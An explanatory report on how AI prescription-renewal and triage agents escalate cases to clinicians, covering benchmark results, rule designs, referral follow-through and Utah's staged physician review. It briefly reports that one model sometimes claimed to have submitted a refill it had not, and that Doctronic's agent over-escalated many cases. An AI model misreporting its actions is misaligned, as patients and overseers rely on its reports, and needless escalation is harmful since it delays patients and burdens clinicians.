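A patient who asks for a refill usually doesn't ask whether she is seriously ill. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, comes closest to testing this situation. It gave ten models tools to book appointments, request refills and message a doctor, then had each one talk to 1,200 simulated patients. The patients had realistic medical records and personalities. Some were anxious or confused, and others played down their symptoms.

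Two language models scored the conversations against criteria written with clinicians. Nearly all the agents completed the patient's request, with pass rates of 93% to 100%. Their pass rates for triage ranged from 32% to 88%, often because they acted on an administrative request without asking about symptoms first:

| Model | Completed the task | Adequate triage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 88% |
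| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 32% |

The triage figures may be too high, because a conversation with little to triage passed by default. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the models that came first and second overall. They did not see the models' names, and their scores were usually within one point of clinicians' scores on a five-point scale. The large gaps between models are therefore probably real, but the small gaps near the top are less certain.

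Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest model, sometimes reported submitting a refill when it had not. A similar error would be dangerous in an escalation, because a patient who reads "I've let the doctor know" will reasonably wait for a call. The software should therefore show that message only after the handover has gone through.

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model changed its action when they changed the facts of a case. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and turned them into 400 short episodes in which the model had to answer, ask, abstain or escalate. In some episodes, they deleted an important fact, added an outdated summary, introduced a contradiction, or added a red flag after the request.

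The audit tested five open models, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of the unaltered episodes. That rate fell to 94% when the summary was outdated, 88% when a red flag appeared late, 78% when the record contained a contradiction, and 69% when a fact was missing. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 91% to 12% when the record contained a contradiction.

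One author wrote all the labels, and no clinician checked them, so these figures measure agreement with that author's policy. But some failures are hard to defend under any policy. In one episode, a patient asked for more levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and then mentioned palpitations, tremor and weight loss. The model Gemma-3-4B correctly identified these as symptoms of too much thyroid hormone, but asked a clarifying question instead of escalating.

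### How a model's mistakes differ from a nurse's

Studies of clinics and telephone triage found that nurses tend to miss danger signs because they don't ask about them. Models make this mistake too, but they can also identify a danger sign and explain what it means without escalating. ChatGPT Health noted that the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the fact that he was "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. In PatientAgentBench, agents recognised suicidal thoughts but left out the crisis line. This was the most common safety failure and accounted for nearly all of the rare outright safety failures among the best models.

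Some evidence points to the same gap inside the models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of their three small models. While a model was processing the patient's description, the classifier could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly. By the point where the model chose a letter, the classifier was less accurate for all three models and no better than chance for one. The earlier result shows that the information was present, but doesn't prove that the model ever used it. They also cite a study that found a 53-point "knowledge–action gap" in another small model. Four attempts to adjust that model's internal workings did not reliably fix the gap.

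This matters when a clinic investigates a mistake. A manager can remind a nurse who failed to ask about fainting to ask next time, but adding another question to an agent's script won't help if the agent asked about fainting, recorded the answer and renewed the drug anyway. In that case, the clinic needs a rule that connects the answer to an action.

Rewording that has no clinical meaning can also change a model's answers. An unusual description of symptoms can mislead a nurse, but relabelling the options on her form probably won't change her mind. When You and colleagues reworded their question about missing information, Jev changed at least 15 of its 135 answers. A clinic that edits one sentence of an agent's instructions should therefore rerun its safety tests.

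It is less clear how often agents lose facts over a long conversation. Some agents in PatientAgentBench booked and confirmed the nearest available appointment, overlooking the patient's request for a different time. If an agent can lose a preferred time, it might also lose an ulcer that the patient mentioned ten messages earlier. But these conversations had at most 15 turns, and the researchers did not vary the length to test whether agents did worse in longer ones. In the escalation audit, the whole record fitted into a short transcript, so the models that ignored a contradiction had not lost it over a long conversation.

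### Rules in the prompt

The simplest place to put an escalation rule is the prompt, the written instructions a model receives with each case. Anyone can read and edit these instructions, but the model may not follow them. All ten agents in PatientAgentBench had instructions to ask clarifying questions when needed and to escalate urgent situations, but five handled triage inadequately in more than half of their conversations.

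The escalation audit tested a more detailed prompt. It told the model to check for missing, outdated and conflicting information and for red flags, and warned that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one. The researchers then added a separate program that could overrule the model:

| Model | Missed escalations, plain prompt | Missed escalations, safety checklist | Missed escalations, checklist and program | Needless escalations, checklist and program |
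|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 24% | 7% |

The checklist helped Qwen3.5-9B considerably but made Gemma-3-4B worse. Gemma became more cautious, but it did so by asking for clarification in cases it had previously escalated. "Be careful" is an ambiguous instruction because asking, refusing and escalating can all seem careful.

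A good prompt can still help. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen. One model then reached 90% accuracy, the highest score in their study. But they ran this test only once and warn that instructions like these can raise or lower accuracy by several points.

### Rules learned in training

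A developer can instead train a model to escalate, rather than rely on written instructions. Jev is a partial example because its maker trained it specifically to give well-calibrated probabilities for a set of actions. On CARE-Bench, its probabilities had the lowest overall error of the five models, but it detected only 3 of the 37 gaps when it had to choose among four actions. Training a model to state its uncertainty accurately doesn't guarantee that it will detect when it should ask.

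DoC, the small model trained on when to commit to a diagnosis, did slightly better at this than much larger models that only had instructions. This suggests that training on the decision can help. But none of these studies trained a model on a specific escalation rule and compared it with the same rule in a prompt or in code, the comparison a clinic would most want. Training also makes a rule harder to inspect and change. If a drug's safety guidance changes, a clinic can edit a prompt or program the same day, but updating a trained rule requires more training and testing.

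### Rules in separate code

Code can enforce a rule whatever the model would prefer to do. The program in the escalation audit searched the text for three kinds of warning and calculated a risk score:

*R* = *w*₁(1 − confidence) + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*M* + *w*₄*H*.

*C*, *M* and *H* are each 1 if the program finds conflicting information, missing information or a high-risk symptom, and 0 otherwise. The weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, set how much each warning counts. If *R* passes an upper threshold, the program escalates the case. If it passes only a lower one, the program replaces the model's answer with a request for clarification. For all five models, the formula worked at least as well without the model's stated confidence, so the benefit came from the written rules.

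The program cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but it needlessly escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that didn't need escalation. Whether it is worth using depends on what share of patients need a doctor. At Qwen3.5-9B's rates, the hypothetical clinic's agent would catch 34 of the 50 patients who need a doctor if it used the checklist alone, and 38 if it used the program. Needless escalations would rise from about 17 to 69. That is 13 more needless escalations for each extra patient caught, which is a worse result overall even if a missed escalation counts as five times as bad as a needless one, as it did in the audit. The program looked better in the audit partly because 31% of the test cases needed escalation, compared with 5% of the clinic's patients.

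The program also relied on exact wording. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on 30 phrases it was built to find and a paraphrase of each, it found all 30 originals and none of the paraphrases. "Shortness of breath" set off an alarm, but "dyspnea", the medical term for it, did not. The program also raised a false alarm at "pharmacy, lot number" because the phrase contains the letters of "arm" and "numb" in that order. Software that compared meanings instead of exact words recognised nine of the ten paraphrased high-risk symptoms but three of the ten phrases for missing information.

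Hand-written rules can fail in a well-established service too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 Online, England's rule-based symptom checker. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to hospital, but the symptom checker referred one, a sudden and sight-threatening form of glaucoma, to a nurse by telephone. Both chatbots also over-triaged a kidney infection that the symptom checker handled correctly. Five emergencies are far too few to rank the systems, but the glaucoma case shows that fixed rules can miss an emergency that a language model would recognise.

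Code is most dependable when it doesn't have to interpret language. The rule "Escalate if the newest prescription has a different dose" compares two numbers, so the patient's phrasing can't affect the result. For symptoms, the agent could ask a direct question and record the answer as yes, no or unknown, and the code could escalate on "yes" or "unknown". The model would still have to interpret "I nearly went over in the shower" as yes, but once it had recorded that answer, its later reasoning couldn't prevent the escalation.

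A program can also keep track of concern over time. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, tried this on synthetic records of hospital patients after surgery. Fixed formulas turned each hour's blood pressure, oxygen level and other signs into a concern score between 0 and 1, and the program escalated at 0.6. A language model only wrote the notes. In the simplest version with a memory,

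new concern = 0.3 × current reading + 0.7 × previous concern.

The score rose much more smoothly than one based on the current hour alone, so staff could see how long a patient had been getting worse. The program escalated at about the same time as the version without a memory, and the study did not show that it made better decisions. A more elaborate version was supposed to respond faster to bad news than to good, but its formula speeds up whenever any of three component scores falls. One of those scores is urgency, which falls when the patient improves, so the formula also speeds up in response to some good news.

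Smoothing can also delay escalation dangerously. Suppose a patient's concern score is 0.2 and her readings suddenly jump to 0.8 and stay there. The smoothed score goes to 0.38, 0.51, 0.59 and then 0.66, so the program escalates at the fourth hourly reading instead of the first. A renewal agent might reasonably use a running score for a gradual problem, such as mild dizziness mentioned at three renewals in a row, but chest pain or black stools should bypass the score and go straight to a clinician.

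## What happens to a patient after the AI escalates?

An escalation protects a patient only if a clinician receives the case, acts in time and makes a good decision. The share of patients in danger whom an escalation rule protects is therefore roughly

sensitivity × share who reach a clinician × share the clinician handles well.

The hypothetical renewal agent escalates 45 of the 50 patients who need a doctor, a sensitivity of 90%. If two thirds of those 45 reach a doctor, and the doctor handles nine in ten of those cases well, the rule protects 27 of the 50 patients, or 54%.

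### Children who never arrive

*Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a systematic review, found that a median of 67.1% of patients referred by community health workers reached a health facility in the six studies that measured it. The rate seems to depend partly on how ill the patient looks. In one programme in Sierra Leone, about 90% of patients with severe malaria completed the referral, but only 1% of those with a negative malaria test did. Patients may therefore be less likely to complete a referral when an agent escalates them because of something they can't feel, such as an abnormal kidney test.

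The best tracking of referrals comes from Bugoye in western Uganda. For *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (2018), Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues had health workers report each referral by text message, then checked the health centre's registers and interviewed the families. Of 136 referred children, 75% reached the health centre, and another 14% went only to places such as private clinics and drug shops. Families who did not go to the health centre said the child had got better, they had no time, somewhere else was easier to reach, or they had other children to look after. Completion fell from 79% on weekdays to 58% at weekends, when some families expected the centre to be closed.

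Referred children who went to the health centre were no more likely to improve than those who didn't. The study was small, and families may have stayed at home because the child was already recovering. But some referrals may also have been unnecessary, or the health centre may have had little to offer.

Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria*, followed 6,286 children under five who had malaria and at least one danger sign:

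| Country | Completed referral | Arrived the same or next day | Died within about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 65.0% | 47.7% | 6.7% |
| Nigeria | 41.3% | 33.1% | 11.7% |
| Uganda | 57.3% | 50.1% | 0.5% |

Reaching a health facility was often not enough. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, 73% of the deaths happened in a health facility. In Nigeria, none of the children admitted to the observed hospitals received the course of tablets that should follow malaria injections.

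The study was meant to find out whether a first dose of treatment could protect children on the way. In an earlier trial, a suppository of the malaria drug artesunate had roughly halved deaths and permanent disability among children who took more than six hours to reach care. Hetzel and colleagues found no survival benefit in routine use. *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate*, a reply from critics, disputes that conclusion. The objection is fair because health workers may have given the drug to sicker children. In *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* (2023), the researchers accept that this could have distorted their estimates, but argue that the drug can't do much if children never reach hospital or if their treatment there is poor.

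A first dose may also make families less likely to follow through on a referral. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral*, another Ugandan study, found that children who received treatment before referral were less likely to complete it. The same could happen if an agent renews lisinopril for 30 days and tells the patient to see a doctor about her faintness. She needs the tablets, but once she has them, she no longer has her most pressing reason to book an appointment.

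Referral completion can be high. In a South African city, *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals* found that 95% of interviewed mothers took their babies to a clinic, or 87% if mothers who denied having been referred count as failures. In Kenya, *Community referral system influencing caregiver health-seeking for childhood pneumonia* identified several barriers, including a two-hour walk that telehealth patients don't have to make. An agent that connects patients to a physician in the same session should lose far fewer of them than the African programmes did, though this may not be true of an agent that advises them to make an appointment.

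### Twenty-eight hours of work a day

Doctronic's agent escalated 28% of cases in its early pilot data, according to TechTarget. At that rate, a large service that receives 1,000 renewal requests a day would escalate 280 of them. If each took a clinician six minutes, the escalations would require 28 hours of clinician time a day.

Besides judging 31% of escalations overly cautious, physicians in the pilot wanted more information before approving 9% of the renewals that the agent recommended, ACDIS reports. Applying both figures to the large service gives:

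| What the agent escalates | Cases a day | Clinician-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it escalates now | 280 | 28.0 |
| The same, with half the overcautious cases removed | 237 | 23.7 |
| The same, with all the overcautious cases removed | 193 | 19.3 |
| No overcautious cases, but also the renewals physicians questioned | 258 | 25.8 |

Halving over-escalation saves a little over four hours. But an agent that always decided as the physicians wanted would save only about two, because it would also have to escalate 65 requests that it now recommends for renewal. (Some of those might need only a lab result, which software could fetch.) A company that promises to reduce its escalation rate should therefore have to show which cases it has stopped escalating.

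About four extra hours of escalation work a day can create a growing backlog. Suppose a service has four clinicians who each spend six and a half hours a day on escalations, and together they can handle 260 cases a day. If 237 cases arrive each day, no lasting backlog builds up. If 280 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 working days, 600 cases are waiting, and a new patient waits more than two working days.

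Patients also wait when there is enough capacity on average, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one clinician, random arrivals and cases of varying length,

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average time per case,

where *u* is the share of the time she is busy. With six-minute cases, the average wait is 24 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time, nearly two hours at 95%, and about ten hours at 99%. Several clinicians sharing a queue would do better, but their waits would also rise steeply as they approached full capacity. A service that staffs its queue to keep every clinician busy has more or less chosen to make patients wait.

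Waiting can turn a safe rule into a harmful one. Let *m* be the chance of serious harm if the agent renews the drug, *h* the chance if a clinician decides immediately, and *r* the extra risk from each day without a decision. Escalating is safer only if the wait is shorter than

(*m* − *h*) / *r*.

Suppose renewing a patient's prescription carries a 1% risk, an immediate decision by a clinician carries a 0.2% risk, and each day she waits without tablets adds another 0.2%. Escalation is safer if the wait is shorter than four days, and the risks are equal at four. By the fifth day, she would have been better off if the agent had renewed her prescription, even though the rule correctly identified her as needing a doctor.

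These risks are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for renewals, but the concern is plausible. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a supporter of automated renewal who warns that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. The supporter was arguing for letting AI renew prescriptions, but the warning also applies to patients waiting in the AI's escalation queue.

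An agent should ask how many tablets the patient has left. If she has ten days' supply, a three-day wait for an answer to a routine question does little harm. But if the drug may be causing her symptoms, having more of it doesn't make the wait safer, and she needs a quick decision about whether to take the next dose.

### What a deferral does to the clinician

Studies of deferral usually estimate clinicians' accuracy from decisions they made without AI. But knowing that a model deferred a case could make clinicians more careful, or lead them to misinterpret the lack of a recommendation.

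*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling people that an AI had deferred affected their accuracy. In the study, 198 members of the public judged whether wildlife-camera images that the AI had found difficult contained an animal. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message about the AI, and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder.

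Showing people the AI's guess made them less accurate overall. Half of the guesses were wrong by design, and people were more easily swayed when they were unsure. On images the AI got wrong, participants who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

A larger clinical experiment complicates the simple rule this would suggest, which is to tell the clinician that the agent deferred and hide its opinion. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients in written cases based on real records. Each patient was short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or some combination. Clinicians first worked alone. Then a random half saw all of an AI's predictions, while the rest saw "the model defers to you" in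 place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

| Decisions where the AI would have deferred | Correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician shown the AI's wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinician told that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when the AI misled them. They may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or they may have focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience might help. But the experienced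 group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effect of experience from that of profession.

In the wildlife study, the AI gave either its whole answer or none of it, whereas in the hospital study it answered part of the question and left the rest blank. A handover note can easily be incomplete in the same way. If it lists "no new drugs, no allergies, no side effects" and leaves out kidney function, the physician may assume kidney function is normal. The note is much harder to misread if it includes "Kidney function: not known, please check before renewing."

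The hospital study is also a warning about learning to defer. Suppose a model is wrong 42% of the time on such cases. Deferring to clinicians who are wrong 38% of the time looks worthwhile, but it would do harm if the deferral itself raised their error rate to 45%. (The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. The rise in missed treatments was.)

### When an AI takes the history and a physician decides later

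A more detailed handover can include the whole conversation and a proposed plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. AMIE interviewed patients without giving them a diagnosis or individual advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician could edit both, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

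Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient in every scenario under the same restrictions, and the reviewing physicians didn't know who had done the interview. AMIE's questions covered 64% of the red flags examiners had listed, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. Reviewers accepted its message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

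However, acceptance was a poor guide to quality. Independent physicians rated the reviewer's decision as appropriate in only half of the AMIE cases. The reviewers' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93% of scenarios and made it worse in 22%. In one case, AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers could check the transcript for errors like this and generally corrected them, but they found the work mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long. They also wanted better ways to escalate a case or contact the patient themselves.

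The human comparison groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the study doesn't show that AMIE takes a better history than a physician in her own clinic. The time saving is also uncertain. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases. The AI drafts were about as good as the physicians' own reports but saved no time, because the physicians still had to verify everything.

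In a follow-up study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. The clinic was supposed to give each patient's clinician the transcript and a summary before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read either one.

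The chatbot ran outside the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked receiving it outside their preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice. Clinicians who read the material found it helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

This was an easy test in one important way, because every patient already had an appointment and clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. A patient whose summary went unread still had a visit, though a less informed one, whereas a patient may have no visit if a renewal agent's message goes unread.

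### What the rule has to settle

An escalation rule has to specify who receives the case, by when, with what summary, what the patient should do in the meantime, and what happens if nobody answers. For the 61-year-old who feels faint on lisinopril, it might look like this (a physician would have to set the actual times and advice):

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Who receives the case | The physician on duty, named on a rota |
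| By when | She speaks to the patient within four hours, including at weekends |
| Summary | The decision needed, the drug and dose, when the faintness began, any blood pressure readings, and anything the patient couldn't answer |
| Meanwhile | Whether to take the next tablet, and which symptoms mean calling an ambulance |
| If nobody answers | A second physician receives the case, and the patient gets a message with a number to call |

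Naming a recipient is harder than it looks. In the Boston study, trainee doctors received the transcripts but their supervisors did not, because nobody could predict which supervisor would be on the case. If messages go to a shared inbox instead, everyone can see a message and assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Deadlines need equally careful wording. TechRepublic reports that Legion Health's agreement requires urgent reviews to reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, a case from 4 pm on Friday could enter the queue as late as 4 pm on Wednesday. If the phrase means 24 hours excluding weekends, the limit is 4 pm on Monday. Under either reading, the deadline is met once the case joins the queue, even if no clinician has opened it.

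The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's agent must also "immediately escalate" signs of suicidality or mania, but the agent can meet this requirement by sending the case to a queue that nobody reads until Monday. Neither requirement sets a deadline for a clinician to respond to a suicidal patient. The deadline should be in minutes, and the patient should have a crisis line on the screen while she waits.

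Clinicians can respond much faster. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns a GP to every conversation and requires the GP to rate each reply within 15 minutes. This takes a lot of clinicians' time, which is partly why the Google researchers designed their system for later review. A renewal service could have clinicians available immediately for its most urgent triggers and leave questions about a missing lab result until the next day.

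The summary could follow SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation), a short format clinicians already have. It suits an escalation better than AMIE's long notes, as long as the physician can also open the full transcript. The agent could also help the patient prepare while she waits. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults, people who used a structured preparation agent were more likely to feel ready for their appointment than those who used an ordinary chatbot. They answered the survey right after the chat, so it can't show whether the appointments went better.

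If the physician who takes the case isn't the patient's usual doctor, the usual doctor also needs to know the outcome. Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell them, its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). The company sends its refill data to Surescripts, where another doctor's record system can find it. But a refill history may not explain why a physician declined to renew a drug, so the patient's usual doctor could prescribe it again the following week. In England, a pharmacist must notify the patient's GP practice by the next working day. The State of Utah slides list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among changes to the pilot, so Doctronic's practice may have changed since Pavelle spoke in March.

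If no clinician answers by the deadline, the software has to pass the case to someone else and keep it open until a clinician records a decision. The patient may not answer the clinician's calls, so the rule also needs to set how many times she calls and what she does after the last attempt. The service should report how many escalations the agent sent, how many ended in a clinician's decision, and how long they took. In Bugoye, where Jarolimova and colleagues followed up nearly every referral, the phone credit for reporting referrals cost 67 cents a month for each health worker.

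## How much evidence justifies removing the human reviewer?

Utah reduces physician review of its prescribing agents in stages. It decides when to reduce review mainly based on concordance, the rate at which reviewing clinicians agree with the AI.

### The stages of review

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the pills. After that, they review only a sample. The other companies' stages are similar, but their pass marks differ:

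| Company | Review before issue | Review after issue | Long-term sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; no stated pass mark | Next 1,000 patients; no stated pass mark | 5–10% of renewals a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | Two physicians review every prescription; at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Weekly review | At least 10% a month, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

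Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later phases differently, with the company checking 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. The contract requires a review of every second-phase decision, and the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board the same thing in April. Checking 10% of 1,000 cases gives 100 reviews, and finding no serious errors in them would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. If all 1,000 cases were reviewed without a serious error, that limit would be about 0.3%.

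The state's later requirement of 250 prescriptions in each medication group is an improvement, but the groups may be too broad. If they match the classes in the formulary, one group contains the hay fever drug cetirizine, the steroid prednisone and the painkiller ketorolac. That group could reach 250 prescriptions with cetirizine alone, and all three drugs would then qualify for lighter review.

The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the contract counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If the 250 prescriptions come from only 100 patients, they provide less evidence than prescriptions for 250 different patients would, because a patient who is easy to assess once will probably be easy to assess again.

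### What 250 cases can rule out

To pass, Legion's agent must exceed 98% agreement with physicians on 250 requests, which means they must agree with at least 246 of its decisions. An observed rate of 246 in 250 has a 95% confidence interval of about 96.0% to 99.4%. An agent whose true rate is 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one whose true rate is 99% would fail about one time in nine.

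The second test is much harder to pass by luck. Legion needs at least 991 agreements in 1,000, and an agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would almost certainly fail. But by the end of the test, about 30 decisions that physicians disagreed with would already have taken effect.

Serious harm should be rarer than disagreement, so ruling it out takes more cases. The calculation used earlier for error-free cases also gives the highest rate of serious harm, *r*, that is still compatible with *n* clean renewals at 95% confidence:

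*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The last column applies this to the hypothetical large service, which receives 1,000 requests a day and renews 720 of them:

| Renewals without serious harm | Highest compatible rate | Patients harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | About 9 a day |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | About 12 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 5 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 every two weeks |

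These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a clean record from the first phase is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a physician could stop a dangerous renewal before the patient received it, so the record reflects the physician's work as well as the agent's. Some harms also take months to appear, such as kidney damage from a drug that someone should have stopped.

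After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases in which its system and physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but the company did the rating itself, and the ratings could not cover cases in which the agent and the physician made the same mistake.

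Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has a related problem, because some hard stops are rare. Suppose 1% of its patients are pregnant. About three of the 300 cases would then involve pregnancy, and catching all three is compatible with missing up to 63% of pregnant patients in the long run. The company could add invented patients to the test. If the agent caught all 59 of 59 invented pregnancies, the company could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, at least for patients who describe their pregnancies much as the invented ones do.

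### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published the first results in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in the 72% of cases it did not escalate. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician accepted 91% of these recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

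For every 1,000 requests, the results come to:

| Agent's decision and physician's view | First physician only | Accepted if either physician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew; accepted | 655 | 698 |
| Renew; more information needed | 65 | 22 |
| Escalate; appropriate | 193 | 193 |
| Escalate; overly cautious | 87 | 87 |
| Share of needed escalations caught | 75% | 90% |

The last row shows the agent's sensitivity, which matters most in deciding whether to remove the reviewer. The agent escalated 193 of the 258 patients who needed it by the first physician's standard, and 193 of 215 by the either-physician standard. The widely reported figures of 91% and 97% don't measure sensitivity, because they cover only the renewals the agent recommended.

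The second review could only make the agent look better, because the second physician could approve renewals that the first had questioned but did not review those that the first had accepted. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, and it is a known source of bias in studies of diagnostic tests.

If the second physician had reviewed all 720 recommended renewals and been exactly as demanding as the first, she would have questioned 65 of them: 22 that the first also questioned and 43 that the first had accepted. Both physicians would have accepted only 612, or 85%. If an objection from either one counted as a reason to escalate, the agent would have caught 64% of the patients who needed escalation. The same opinions from the same two physicians could therefore support an acceptance rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on which renewals each physician reviews and how the state counts their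 objections.

In this example, the physicians would agree with each other on 88% of the renewals, slightly less often than the first agrees with the agent. It is therefore quite plausible that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as with each other, as the State of Utah slides claim. Checking this would require two physicians to review the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

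The two groups of cases may also have had different kinds of review. The state's data sheet, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box*, describes "a human telehealth appointment" for escalated patients. A physician at an appointment can ask her own questions, whereas the physicians who reviewed recommended renewals judged them on what the AI had gathered.

None of these three accounts gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample was 250 requests, the 75% sensitivity would have a confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. Even an interval that wide would show that the agent fell well short of catching 95% of the patients whom the first physician would have escalated. A bigger sample would not show how many of the missed patients were in danger and how many merely lacked a recent lab result.

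Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, but the state has begun an independent evaluation. Stevens (2026) reported in October, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that the state is also building outside checks into newer pilots. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets state-vetted auditors use de-identified patient data for statistical validation. These checks should reduce the company's influence over the results, but an outside physician who reads the same incomplete transcript can still miss the same problem.

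### When both of them are wrong

Suppose a woman's kidney function has fallen since her last prescription. She doesn't know this, and the agent has no lab result that would show it. The physician reads the agent's notes and approves the renewal, so the pilot counts the case as one in which the physician agreed with the agent.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a pharmacy record may lack, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It recommends encouraging Doctronic to obtain patients' health records, but not requiring it. One reason is that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the formulary includes metformin, for which the memorandum cites kidney tests as relevant. The memorandum also proposes requiring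 current lab results for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.

The memorandum argues more convincingly that many ordinary renewals rely on just as little information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. It would be unfair to demand perfection from an agent if the usual alternative is a hurried approval. However, the memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons don't fully justify the pilot, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. It adds that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because the people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients.

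High agreement can also reflect an easy group of patients. Legion's eligibility rules exclude many of the riskiest patients, so perhaps only 1% of eligible patients need a doctor. An agent that renewed every prescription would then have an 89% chance of passing Legion's first test, despite missing every patient who needed a doctor. A test with a pass mark for agreement therefore needs a separate one for sensitivity.

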